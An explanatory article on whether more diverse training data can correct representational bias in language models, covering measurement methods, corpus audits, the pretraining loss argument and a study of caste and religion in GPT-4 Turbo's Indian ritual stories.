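# Can more diverse training data correct representational bias in language models?

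## What representational bias is and where it can enter a language model

Representational bias in a language model is a systematic skew in how often, or in what way, the model's output depicts social groups. A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, is a program that has learned from a very large body of text, its corpus, to predict how a piece of writing continues. A user who asks for a story seldom specifies the sex, race or religion of its characters, so the model fills in those details, and a pattern forms over many requests. Researchers disagree about where a skewed pattern comes from. A more diverse corpus should remove the skew if the corpus causes it, but only part of the skew if training or text generation adds its own.

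Suppose 80% of people in a region belong to one religion and 20% to another, and someone asks a model 100 times, each time in a new conversation, for a story about a wedding there. If about 80 of the stories showed the majority religion, the model's output would match the region. If 95 did, chance would be an unlikely explanation. With an 80% chance of the majority religion in each story, the count would have a standard deviation of 4, so 95 is almost four standard deviations above the expected 80. A single user is unlikely to notice this skew, because each story is unobjectionable on its own and the skew appears only in the count. *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (Seth, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this kind on OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, using stories of births, weddings and deaths in four Indian states.

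### Kinds of representational harm

Much of the vocabulary comes from Kate Crawford, a scholar of the social effects of AI, who gave a keynote on bias at the NIPS machine-learning conference in 2017. Crawford separated harms of allocation, in which a system withholds something like a loan or a job from a group, from harms of representation, in which a system's depiction of a group reinforces its subordinate place. Sun, Gaut and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*, took four kinds of representational harm from the talk:

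- Stereotyping reinforces existing generalisations about a group.
- Denigration is the use of culturally or historically derogatory terms.
- Non-recognition is a system's failure to register a group correctly, or at all. Packt Hub, a technology site that published notes on the keynote, gives the example of camera software that labelled Asian faces as blinking.
- Under-representation is a disproportionately low presence. Crawford's example was an image search for CEOs that returned one woman, at the bottom of the page.

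The same notes list a fifth kind, ex-nomination, which means leaving a dominant group unnamed because it is treated as the norm. Later authors use different categories. *On Measures of Biases and Harms in NLP* (2021), for instance, uses "erasure" for a lack of adequate representation, intentional or not.

The wedding tally is a case of under-representation, which is mostly what the dispute over diverse training data is about. Much of the evidence, however, comes from measuring stereotyping. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found 58 with techniques for measuring or reducing stereotyping, compared with 43 for all other representational harms combined.

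Bias in representation can change without a change in bias in association. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad benchmark, illustrates the difference with four short generated texts that contain five male words ("he", "son") and two female ones. The male share of 5/7, or 71%, measures representation. The texts that mention a mathematician contain three male words and one female, and this share of 75% measures association. Adding a hundred texts about female nurses would swing the overall count towards women but leave the share for mathematicians at 75%. Evidence that a remedy reduces stereotypes is therefore only indirect evidence about its effect on under-representation.

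### The stages at which a skew can enter

Developers begin by choosing and filtering a corpus, mostly from the web. Their choice of sources determines how much text covers each group, and their filters may remove more of some groups' writing than of others'. Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *Societal Biases in Language Generation*, cite a warning that deleting every text with a "bad" word also deletes the conversation of marginalised people. Even a crude word count shows that corpora are uneven. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, found that male terms made up 2.07% of a 100-million-word corpus and female terms 1.03%. In their reconstruction of the much larger corpus used to train BERT, an early Google model, the figures were 1.83% and 1.30%.

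In the next stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) or, in BERT's case, a hidden one. A skew could arise here if training fits common patterns more closely than rare ones. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer requests.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on examples of good answers (instruction data) and on human judgements of which answer is better (preference data). They often use reinforcement learning, which makes highly rated outputs more probable. The raters' tastes and assumptions may then bias the output. Dimgba, Oba and colleagues (2025) note this risk for reinforcement learning from human feedback in *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations*.

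Bias can also enter in two ways once the model is in use. The wording of a prompt can make the model draw on a narrower range of text than the user intended. For example, an English request for a story about India may lead it to rely on what English-language writers have written about India. Sampling, the step in which software selects the output from the model's probabilities, can favour likely tokens so strongly that rare groups appear less often or not at all.

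More diverse pretraining text changes only the corpus. It can cure the bias completely only if everything downstream passes the corpus's shares through unchanged.

### Conditional distributions and temperature

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given all the text so far. These probabilities form a conditional distribution, so they change when the preceding text changes. A religion's share of the whole corpus can therefore differ from its share of the stories a model writes when asked for one about a wedding in a particular region.

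Temperature is a setting that changes a model's word probabilities before the software draws the next word. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. For example, at the word that determines the religion in a wedding story, a model might give the majority's word a probability of 0.8 and the minority's 0.2. At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 0.7 the probabilities become 0.88 and 0.12. At T = 0.5 the power is 2, so they become 0.64 and 0.04, which rescale to 0.94 and 0.06. A model whose probabilities matched its training text exactly could therefore still write 94 majority weddings in 100 at T = 0.5.

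As the temperature T approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy search, which always picks the most likely token. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to more than a chosen total. Under top-k or nucleus sampling, a token outside the kept set cannot be chosen at that step.

Raising probabilities to a power above one is called sharpening. It doesn't always hurt minorities, because it favours the most likely words, and a large group's probability may be split among many words. Suppose the majority's 0.8 is divided evenly among five names for its ceremony, at 0.16 each, while the minority has a single name at 0.2. At T = 0.5 the minority's share rises from 0.20 to about 0.24, and greedy search picks the minority's name every time. Whether sharpening raises or lowers a minority's share in a real model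 has to be measured.

### Three yardsticks for the same output

To put one number on the gap between two sets of shares, researchers often use total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TVD(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(i) − Q(i)|

Here P(i) and Q(i) are the shares of group i in the two distributions. If a model's stories are split 95% to 5% between two religions and the region's population is split 80% to 20%, both differences are 0.15, so the distance is 0.15. This means 15 of every 100 stories would have to switch from one religion to the other for the shares to match. The distance ranges from 0, when the shares are identical, to 1, when the distributions don't overlap.

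The measure doesn't show which group is overrepresented. An output of 65% and 35% is as far from 80% and 20% as the 95% and 5% output is, although the first overrepresents the minority. The measure also changes little when a small group disappears. If a group with 2% of the population is missing from the output and the others absorb its share, the distance is only 0.02. Scales vary as well. When the target is equal shares among k groups, the distance is at most (k − 1)/k, which is 0.5 for two groups. *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) divides by that maximum so that scores range from 0 to 1.

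Every such distance needs a reference distribution, which is the set of shares the output should match. Three choices are common, and with invented but plausible figures, they give very different results for the same 100 stories, split 95 to 5.

| Reference distribution | Majority / minority | Distance from a 95 / 5 output |
|---|---|---|
| Population of the region | 80% / 20% | 0.15 |
| Wedding passages in the corpus | 96% / 4% | 0.01 |
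| A chosen target, here equal shares | 50% / 50% | 0.45 |

The model seems to amplify the majority when its output is compared with the population. But the output is slightly less skewed than its source passages in the corpus, so the skew looks inherited.

Researchers often choose a reference based on what data they can get. Seth and colleagues used the Indian census because, they explain, good information about GPT-4's training data was not available. Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024), in *Laissez-Faire Harms*, compared stories about Americans with the US census. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) uses population shares where reliable statistics exist and equal shares where they don't, as with body type. Dimgba and colleagues aimed for equal shares and put the words "equal and balanced" in their prompts because "fair" and "unbiased" had proved too vague. When asked what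 "unbiased" meant, a GPT-4 model gave several different definitions. Which reference should be the target is a separate and partly moral question.

Identifying the cause of a skew in a model's output requires comparing the output with the training corpus. Inherited bias is a skew no larger than the one in comparable training text, while bias amplification is a skew in the same direction but larger. The result depends on which training text is treated as comparable. Suppose the majority religion accounts for 88% of religious mentions in the whole corpus but 96% in passages about weddings in the region. If a model reproduces the 96% when writing about those weddings, a researcher who compares its output with the whole corpus will wrongly report amplification. A comparison with census figures can't distinguish inherited bias from amplification, because it doesn't show how far the corpus already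 differed from the population.

### Two ways of measuring

Sentence-pair benchmarks take less work to run. StereoSet provides a stereotypical, an anti-stereotypical and an unrelated continuation, and compares the probabilities the model assigns to them. The bias score is the percentage of examples in which the stereotypical option gets a higher probability than the anti-stereotypical one, so a model that favors each equally often scores 50. CrowS-Pairs applies the same scoring to pairs of whole sentences.

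Each WinoBias sentence contains a person identified by occupation, a second person, and a "he" or "she", and the system has to work out whom the pronoun refers to. The tester then compares accuracy on sentences that fit the occupational stereotype with accuracy on sentences that go against it. Sun and colleagues explain why comparing overall accuracy for men and women could miss the bias. A system might link women to "secretary" correctly 60% of the time and men 20%, with the figures reversed for "doctor". The averages for men and women would then be equal, hiding the stereotype.

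These tests don't require a model to generate long text, so they suit small or early models that cannot yet write a coherent story. But the test's writer supplies the groups, so the tests don't measure which group appears when the prompt leaves the choice open. A model could score a perfect 50 on StereoSet and still produce majority weddings 95 times in 100. Seth and colleagues add that small changes to the structure of template sentences sometimes reverse the conclusion. Trhlik and colleagues report only a limited correlation between such probes and tests on actual tasks.

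The other method, used in the wedding example, is to repeat an open-ended prompt many times and count how often each group appears in the responses. Shieh and colleagues collected 1,000 responses to each of 100 prompts from each of five models current in 2023, or half a million texts. This method measures under-representation directly if the labels are sound, but labelling is the hard part. Seth and colleagues read their stories by hand for signs such as Vedic chants or a mosque, and could not clearly label about 8% of them. Shieh and colleagues inferred race from first names, splitting each name among racial groups according to how people with that name had described themselves in Florida's voter records. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* uses word lists, but acknowledges that such counts can be brittle, partly because stereotypes may lead writers to mark groups differently, as with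 "female nurse" and "male nurse".

The form of the request matters too. Dimgba and colleagues asked for 24 stories at once, so each story depended on the ones before it, and the model could balance the list as it went. The model can't do this across a hundred separate conversations, so a tally of those results estimates its conditional distribution under the sampling settings used.

Text-generation settings can also change a bias score without any change in the model. Sheng and colleagues generated text from three older models with several methods and scored it on measures for which zero is ideal. Beam search, which keeps a handful of the most probable partial texts and discards the rest, scored as least biased. It also produced the least varied writing, but none of the measures accounted for variety.

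## The view that the bias comes from the training data

According to the data-centred view, a language model depicts groups unevenly because the text it learned from does. *Mirror, Mirror, on the Wall, Who's the Fairest of Them All?* (Xiang, 2024) compares AI to a mirror that imperfectly reflects a society's patterns, both just and unjust. The comparison has a mathematical basis for language models, because pretraining rewards a model for reproducing the proportions in its corpus.

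### Why the pretraining objective favours matching the corpus

For each token in a pretraining passage, the model receives a penalty, called the loss, equal to the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave that token. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, 0.5 gives 0.69 and 0.05 gives 3.00. Training adjusts the model to lower the average loss over the corpus.

Suppose a wedding story in the corpus reaches the word that reveals the couple's religion. In 80% of such passages the majority's word follows, and in 20% the minority's. If the model gives the majority's word a probability of q and the minority's 1 − q, its average loss at that point is

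L(q) = −0.8 ln q − 0.2 ln(1 − q)

The slope of this curve is −0.8/q + 0.2/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = 0.8. This point is the minimum because the curve bends upwards everywhere. The loss is 0.50 at q = 0.8, 0.64 at q = 0.95 and 0.69 at q = 0.5. It grows without limit as q approaches 1, so a model that gave minority weddings zero probability would have an infinite loss at the first one in the corpus.

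The same holds for any number of possible tokens. Let p(i) be the share of passages in which token i comes next, and q(i) the model's probability for it. Because ln x is never more than x − 1, and equals it only at x = 1,

Σ p(i) ln(q(i)/p(i)) ≤ Σ p(i) (q(i)/p(i) − 1) = Σ q(i) − Σ p(i) ≤ 0

where the sums run over the tokens that occur. Rearranged, this means that the average loss, −Σ p(i) ln q(i), can never fall below −Σ p(i) ln p(i), and reaches that floor only when every q(i) equals p(i).

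The result depends on the logarithm in the training objective. If training rewarded only the number of correct guesses, the best strategy would be to guess the majority every time, which is right in 80% of cases. Guessing in proportion to the shares would be right in only 68% (0.8² + 0.2²).

The argument extends from single words to whole stories because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. A model that matches the corpus at every step will therefore produce each continuation of an opening as often as the corpus does. Sampled at temperature 1, it would write about 80 majority weddings out of every 100.

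This proof is about an ideal model and assumes that the model has enough capacity to fit every context, that the corpus is large enough to reveal the true shares, and that training reaches the minimum. It covers a base model sampled at temperature 1, with no tokens cut off, and prompts that resemble the training text. The last condition is the hardest to meet. Almost any prompt longer than a few words is new, so the corpus contains no exact share to copy, and the model has to generalise from similar passages in a way the proof doesn't determine.

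Training also pushes a model less strongly to match the data's proportions for small groups. If a model cuts a 20% group to 5%, its average loss at that word rises by 0.14. Cutting a 2% group to 0.5%, the same fourfold error, raises it by only 0.013. A model whose average loss is slightly above the minimum could therefore be badly wrong about a small group.

### What audits of corpora have found

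Trhlik and colleagues found about twice as many male terms as female ones in the 100-million-word BabyLM corpus. They also counted terms for ethnicity, religion and sexuality in that corpus and in their reconstruction of BERT's training text, which has about 3 billion tokens.

| Terms, as a share of the corpus | BabyLM | BERT (reconstructed) |
|---|---|---|
| Caucasian | 0.049% | 0.067% |
| Black | 0.035% | 0.062% |
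| Asian | 0.014% | 0.034% |
| Christian | 0.034% | 0.065% |
| Muslim | 0.007% | 0.028% |
| Jewish | 0.008% | 0.007% |
| LGBTQ+ | 0.017% | 0.022% |

Christian terms make up about two thirds of the terms for these three religions in both corpora. The ethnicity figures probably understate the skew, since the count omits white characters who aren't described as white.

FineWeb, an open collection of English web text, has over 15 trillion tokens, and its companion FineWeb-2 has over 3 trillion words in 1,868 combinations of language and script, according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026). *FineWeb-CLaR* (Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues, 2026) audited all 30.9 billion documents in the two collections by region and found that the amount of text varied between regions by a factor of more than 100. British English, the largest combination of language and country, had 1.33 billion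 documents, while Chichewa from Malawi had 546, although the language has millions of speakers.

These regional figures are rough. Al Ghussin and colleagues inferred the region from web addresses and could assign one to only 26% of documents. American sites tend to use generic addresses such as .com, which probably explains why British English ranks above American English. Even the most confident labels matched the server's location only 22% of the time. The audit did find some text for every pairing of a world region with one of 14 cultural topics, so at this level of detail the problem is small shares rather than missing text. An earlier version, which used a sample of the English text, had shown no text for the whole Caribbean.

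Training data can also be skewed within a single language. In *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) searched six pretraining corpora for 1,813 pairs of American and British variants. The share of American spellings averaged 73% in Wikipedia and 87% in a corpus of books, and the other four corpora fell in between. American forms also made up 76% of the matches in 21 post-training datasets. The models they tested wrote American English by default, as the data-centred view predicts.

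Some of the skew comes from curation rather than from the web itself. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran four pretraining filters on English web sentences. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, a list of sexual terms that developers had used to clean the widely used C4 corpus caught 77% of those mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning cisgender people. A list of slurs caught a slightly higher share of the sentences mentioning cisgender people. Because these figures exclude sentences that no filter flagged, they don't measure how likely any particular mention is to be removed. They do suggest that deleting less is an easy way to diversify a corpus. Human annotators would have kept 88.5% of the filter-flagged sentences they read, although the researchers had deliberately included many on which the automated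 systems disagreed.

Models' religious defaults are skewed in the same direction as the term counts. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that four models mostly described people as Christian or unaffiliated, and that Hindus, Jews and Muslims were rare or absent in most cases. It attributes this to training, but it compared the models' output with US population figures, which can't show whether the models inherited the bias from their training data or amplified it.

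### Why the text behind a prompt can be more skewed than the population

A faithful model copies the text that fits the prompt, but that text can differ greatly from the population because groups differ in how much they write and how much others write about them. Xiang describes a similar problem with StreetBump, an app launched in Boston in 2012 that used phone sensors to find potholes. People in poorer neighbourhoods were less likely to own smartphones, so the data understated the potholes there.

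For text, the effect takes one line of arithmetic. A group's share of the passages on a subject depends on its share of the population and on the number of such passages per member:

share of passages = (population share × passages per person) / (the same product, summed over all groups)

In the region with the 80 to 20 split, suppose the corpus has six times as many wedding passages per person for the majority as for the minority. The majority's share of wedding passages is (0.8 × 6)/(0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 1), or 96%. A model that matches its training data would reproduce that share.

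The rates can also differ between languages, so the skew may depend on the language of the prompt. They do not always favour the majority. If writers mention religion mainly when it is unusual, for example, the minority's share would rise. Defenders of the data-centred view can therefore accept that a model is far more skewed than the census and still hold that the data explains all of the skew.

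### Four meanings of "more diverse data"

A developer could diversify a corpus by adding more mentions of a group, more varied contexts, more authors from the group or more languages, and these changes have different effects. Suppose the corpus has 10,000 passages about weddings in the region, 9,600 on the majority and 400 on the minority.

Adding 10,000 election news reports that mention the minority would raise its share of the corpus. But the wedding passages would still be split 96 to 4, so an ideal model's wedding stories wouldn't change.

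Making the contexts more varied means adding the group to the kinds of text where it is scarce. In this example, 2,000 more passages about minority weddings would bring the split to 80 to 20, though they wouldn't help with stories about funerals. Counterfactual data augmentation does this automatically by adding copies of training sentences with the demographic terms swapped. When Trhlik and colleagues applied it to gender, the BabyLM corpus grew by about 59%. The method works better for "he" and "she" than for religion, because changing "Hindu" to "Muslim" in a wedding story leaves the Vedic chants in place.

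Text about a group doesn't always come from the group. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026), an analysis of image captions, cites earlier findings that web images from African countries often reflect Western perspectives. A corpus could likewise contain many passages about minority weddings, all by outsiders who describe the same two customs. Diversity of authorship is hard to audit, because a web address doesn't identify the author. A large number of documents can also come from only a few sources. In a third of the language-and-country combinations that Al Ghussin and colleagues analysed by topic, one website supplied more than half of the documents. An audit by Longpre and colleagues (2024), cited in *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025), found that less than 0.2% of the text, speech and video data it examined came from South America, which has about 5% of the world's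 people.

Adding languages usually brings in more authors and subjects, but the proof does not guarantee that the benefit will carry over to English. A Hindi passage and an English prompt are different contexts, and a model could match the shares in each language separately. Whether Hindi text changes English stories depends on how the model generalises. The datasets that researchers build for language technology do not fill the gaps either. *AtlasNLP* (2026) found no datasets explicitly linked to 39 of 197 countries.

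Showing a group in more varied contexts is the most direct remedy for under-representation, because it changes the proportions in the training data that the model is meant to copy. Adding new authors affects how a group is portrayed more than how often it appears.

### The view in public debate and in law

The best-known public argument over this view began in June 2020, when users of PULSE, a Duke University system that turns blurry photographs into sharp ones, found that it had turned a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama into a picture of a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, replied on Twitter that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". He wrote that the system made everyone look white because its training set consisted mainly of white people, and that the same system trained on a dataset from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, who co-led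 Google's Ethical AI team, answered "I'm sick of this framing", according to the AI news site Synced (2020).

The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, collected the tweets that followed. Gebru objected to reducing harms to dataset bias. LeCun denied saying that only data matters, and listed five causes of societal bias: the data, the features, the architecture, the objective function and the way people deploy the system. But LeCun called data "the primary source of bias" in modern systems. Engineers used to design by hand the features a system looked for, and those features reflected their assumptions. Deep learning systems learn their own features from raw inputs, so on this argument the data is the most likely main source of bias. LeCun's preferred remedy was to equalise how often each category appears during training.

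LeCun's Senegal example is a good test of whether data determines the direction of a bias, but a weaker test of whether it determines the size. A dataset of mainly white faces doesn't by itself explain why a system would make everyone look white, since a system that copied its data's proportions would produce some faces of other groups. Yoav Goldberg, a language-technology researcher, raised this problem in the thread, writing that systems often amplify a small bias in their data.

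El Mahdi El Mhamdi, another researcher, argued that the choice of loss also matters. El Mhamdi wrote that a system trained on the whole American population would make almost everyone look white if it minimised squared error, but might make more people look Black if it minimised absolute error. The direction of this effect is doubtful. If 0 stands for the majority and 1 for a 20% minority, squared error is lowest at the average, 0.2, and absolute error is lowest at the median, 0, which is the majority's value. But El Mhamdi's broader point holds, because the same data leads to different outputs under different losses. The case for blaming the data is stronger for language models than for PULSE, partly because the loss used to train language models rewards matching the whole distribution.

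Article 10 of the EU's AI Act includes a version of the same idea. It requires the data used to train, validate and test high-risk systems to be "relevant, sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, developers must also look for biases likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take measures against them. The data should represent the people on whom the system will be used, rather than give every group an equal share or match the makeup of the web.

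The duty does not apply yet. It was due to take effect in August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as screening job applicants. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments, moved that date to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI in regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028, as listed in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026. Article 10 covers only high-risk systems, so it wouldn't normally apply to a chatbot that writes wedding stories.

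The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also allows, but does not require, developers of other AI systems and models to process sensitive personal data, such as religion or ethnicity, when that is strictly necessary to detect and correct certain biases. According to its preamble, harmful biases can also result from the actions of those who use a high-risk system, so the law doesn't treat data as the only cause.

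### What the view predicts

In its strict form, the data-centred view predicts that a well-trained base model, sampled at temperature 1 on prompts that resemble its training text, will show each group about as often as comparable passages in the corpus do. If 96% of the corpus's wedding passages show the majority group, about 96% of the model's wedding stories should too. A rate of 90% or 99% over many thousands of stories would count against the view, but a difference between the stories and the census would not, because the corpus may itself differ from the census.

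If this view is right, retraining the model after changing the share in the wedding passages from 96% to 80% should also move the stories to about 80%. Two models with different architectures but the same corpus should show similar skews, and a better-trained model should match the corpus more closely than a worse one. The last prediction has some indirect support. Trhlik and colleagues found that models with better language skills also had higher stereotype scores, with correlations of 0.83 across nine BabyLM models and 0.75 across 16 standard ones. But the same pattern would appear if models exaggerated their corpus more as they improved.

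On the strict view, any new skew that appears after post-training would have to come from the instruction or preference data. LeCun's claim that data is the primary source is weaker. It allows some amplification, as long as the data accounts for most of the bias and changing the data removes most of it.

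## The view that the model adds bias of its own

A model could also exaggerate the skew in its data or add a new one. Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google Brain, made the general case for this in 2021, drawing mostly on image classifiers. In 2025 Seth and colleagues applied it to language models. They analyzed thousands of stories set in India and argued that GPT-4 Turbo almost entirely left out a religious minority that its training text must have included, so more diverse data alone might not be enough.

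### Hooker's case against blaming only the data

Hooker's *Moving beyond “algorithmic bias is a data problem”* (2021) disputes, partly on practical grounds, the belief that a model merely reflects the bias in its dataset. Developers can rebalance a dataset by giving some examples more weight in training, but only if they know in advance which attribute is causing the harm. They also need reliable labels for that attribute and for any proxy, as surname can be for caste. Few large datasets have such labels. People often find questions about race or religion intrusive, so the answers are incomplete, and datasets define racial categories inconsistently.

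This requirement is hard to meet for text. To rebalance the wedding passages in a web corpus, a developer would have to find them among billions of documents and identify the religion in each. Adding new passages is easier, since a developer can commission 2,000 stories about minority weddings without labelling the old ones. But the developer still has to know which group is missing from which kinds of text.

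The rest of Hooker's essay is about how developers build and train the model. Standard training minimizes average error, and a small group contributes little to that average. If a developer also wants a smaller model or stronger privacy, the model has to lose some accuracy, and average error rises least when the loss falls on rare cases. Hooker compares this tradeoff to building a house with a fixed number of bricks, where a bigger living room leaves fewer for the other rooms.

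Even the length of training matters, because neural networks tend to learn common patterns early and rare ones late. Stopping early leaves the rare ones only partly learned, and the resulting errors barely affect the average loss.

Differential privacy is another of Hooker's examples. It limits how much a model can reveal about any single training example, usually by capping each example's influence and adding random noise. Unusual examples would otherwise have the most influence, so the cap affects them most. In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) found that a gender classifier was less accurate on black faces than on white ones, and that training with differential privacy widened the gap.

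Later results were mixed. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) describes a case in which private training cut accuracy by 7 percentage points on well-represented classes and by 68 on an underrepresented one. But on two other datasets, the minority group did not always lose more. The paper suggests that the outcome also depends on the type of model, the privacy method and the complexity of each group's data.

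### What compression did to a face classifier

Hooker's main example is compression, which makes a network smaller and cheaper to run. Compression can be done by pruning, which removes some of the network's weights (the numbers it learns in training), or by quantisation, which stores them less precisely. The supporting experiment is now mainly of historical interest. In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell whether a celebrity in a photograph was blond. Blond women made up 14% of the training photographs and blond men 0.85%. They also trained versions in which they gradually removed 95% of the weights.

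Overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 94.73% to 93.39%, but errors increased unevenly. The figures below for the pruned model are calculated from the relative increases the researchers reported.

| Error | Men, full network | Men, pruned | Women, full network | Women, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled blond when not blond | 0.93% | 1.39% | 4.12% | 4.38% |
| Labelled not blond when blond | 62.65% | 67.9% | 19.09% | 26.8% |

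Hooker and colleagues emphasised the top row, where the error rate rose by 49.54% for men and 6.32% for women. They linked the difference to the scarcity of blond men in the training set. But the top row covers men who aren't blond, and they are common. The errors on blond men are in the bottom row, where pruning raised the error rate more for women, both in percentage points and in relative terms. The experiment shows that a design choice can shift errors between groups while the average hardly changes, but not that the rarest group always suffers most.

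Classification errors also differ from under-representation, because a classifier labels whichever photographs it receives, while a model that writes stories determines who appears in them. Hooker's evidence therefore makes it plausible that a language model adds bias of its own, but doesn't measure how much. Hooker warns that treating bias as a data problem lets the people who design models treat it as someone else's responsibility, but doesn't ask developers to ignore data.

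### The test on GPT-4 Turbo

Seth and colleagues chose births, weddings and deaths because the ceremonies usually reveal a family's religion and often its caste. Caste is a hereditary hierarchy of several thousand groups, which originated in Hinduism but also exists among other Indians. For affirmative action, the Indian government recognises three disadvantaged categories:

- Scheduled Castes include the Dalits, whom the hierarchy places at the bottom.
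- Scheduled Tribes are tribal communities outside the caste system.
- Other Backward Classes are middle castes that remain marginalised.

Everyone else belongs to the General castes, the socially dominant group.

The baseline prompt asked for a 500-word story about one of three rituals in one of four named states, and each request started a new conversation. Two other versions included the stories generated so far and asked for either "another story" or "a different story". Each of the three versions came in two forms. One didn't mention caste, and the researchers used those stories to measure religion. The other asked the model to mention the main participants' caste "if and where relevant". The researchers generated 100 stories for each combination of ritual, state, version and form, for a total of 7,200.

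Seth and colleagues report in their appendix that they used the default temperature of 1 and no penalty for repeated words. They also list the prompts they rejected. They decided against asking outright for another religion or caste, because a model trained to follow instructions would comply, revealing nothing about its defaults.

To label caste, the researchers looked up each name in lists published by the central and state governments, and searched the web for any name they didn't find there. They counted a story about the Dhobi, a community of washermen in Uttar Pradesh, as Scheduled Caste. Another story described the funeral customs of the "Dashkumar" caste, but they found no match for the name and recorded it as invented. They then compared the shares with figures from the 2011 census using a chi-squared test, which measures how surprising a set of counts would be if every story were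 an independent draw from the population.

### Caste in the stories

The baseline stories heavily overrepresented the General castes. In Uttar Pradesh, their share of the stories exceeded their share of the population by 54 percentage points for births and 57 for deaths, according to the paper's text. The table gives their share of the stories for each prompt version, in the order baseline, "another" and "a different", as labelled in the paper's charts.

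| State (General castes' population share) | Births | Deaths | Weddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uttar Pradesh (20%) | 76 / 73 / 65% | 77 / 23 / 23% | 84 / 39 / 42% |
| Rajasthan (27%) | 70 / 16 / 27% | 78 / 7 / 12% | 78 / 23 / 24% |
| Odisha (15%) | 50 / 11 / 27% | 39 / 9 / 3% | 51 / 15 / 18% |
| Tamil Nadu (5%) | 52 / 12 / 27% | 28 / 12 / 16% | 54 / 29 / 30% |

The chart figures for births in Uttar Pradesh give an excess of 56 points rather than 54. The four population shares shown for that state add up to only 91%, which is a larger source of uncertainty. If all the missing people belonged to the General castes, the General share would be 29% and the excess would be about 47 points, which is still a very large skew.

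Asking for another story lowered the General castes' share in all 12 combinations of state and ritual, but the size of the drop varied widely. In Uttar Pradesh, it was 3 points for stories about births and 54 for stories about deaths. Asking again sometimes overcorrected. In Rajasthan, only 7% of the "another" stories about deaths featured General castes, about a quarter of their share of the population. In Odisha, 70% of the "different" stories about deaths featured Scheduled Tribes, who are 22% of the state's population.

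Asking for "a different" story didn't reliably work better than asking for "another" one, and in three of the four states it left the General castes with a larger share of the birth stories. Seth and colleagues conclude that light prompting doesn't consistently remove the bias. The results also show that GPT-4 Turbo could readily write about other castes, so a complete lack of training text can't explain their low share in the baseline stories.

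More mentions didn't mean greater accuracy. For Odisha, 18.2% of the stories had invented caste names, compared with 4.9% for Tamil Nadu, 2.8% for Rajasthan and 2.4% for Uttar Pradesh. Odisha also had the most stories with invented rituals (96). Its supposedly more diverse stories about deaths often described a "tribal" ritual without naming a tribe. These inventions may mean that the training text contained little about Odisha. If so, better data would improve accuracy even if it didn't change how often each group appeared.

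### Religion in the stories

The skew was more extreme for religion. In Rajasthan and Tamil Nadu, every baseline story that the researchers could label was Hindu, for all three rituals. In Uttar Pradesh, where Muslims are 19% of the population, Hindus appeared in 98% of the stories about births, 98% of those about deaths and all of those about weddings. Neither of the other two prompts produced any Muslim weddings there.

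Odisha was the exception to the overrepresentation of Hindus at baseline. The paper's charts show that Hindus featured in only 83% of the state's baseline stories about deaths, although they are 94% of its population. This conflicts with the paper's text, which describes Hindus as significantly overrepresented at baseline in every state and for every ritual. Asking for "a different" story cut the Hindu share of Odisha's stories about deaths to 3%. The other 97% fell under "other" religions, with many describing tribal rituals and none classed as Muslim.

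Based on the percentages in the charts, about 2 of the 1,200 baseline stories were Muslim, compared with 20 of the 1,200 that followed a request for "another" story and 1 of the 1,200 that followed a request for "a different" story. These counts are approximate because the percentages leave out stories with no clear religion. Rajasthan's "another" stories about deaths came closest to matching the population: 8% of the stories were Muslim, compared with 9% of the population. So the model could write Muslim stories when the prompt didn't mention Muslims, but it almost never did.

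### Marriages between castes

One result went against the researchers' expectations. Marriages across caste lines are still taboo in many Indian families, yet they were far more common in the stories than in life. Seth and colleagues suggest that the model picks the bride's caste and the groom's caste separately. If each partner were an independent draw from the same population, the chance of a mixed couple would be

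Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

where pᵢ is group i's share and the sum runs over the General castes, Other Backward Classes and Scheduled Castes. Each term is the chance that one partner belongs to group i and the other doesn't. In Tamil Nadu the three shares are about 5%, 71% and 24% once the Scheduled Tribes are left out. The sum is 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.71 × 0.29 + 0.24 × 0.76, or about 44%.

The researchers used population shares here too. Their hypothesis can also be checked by applying the same formula to the caste shares in GPT-4 Turbo's own baseline wedding stories, treated as the shares of individual partners. The last column of the table shows the results.

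| State | Actual marriages | Baseline stories | Independent draws from the population | Independent draws from the stories' own shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rajasthan | 2% | 16% | 63% | 19% |
| Odisha | 14% | 45% | 57% | 53% |
| Tamil Nadu | 3% | 39% | 44% | 51% |
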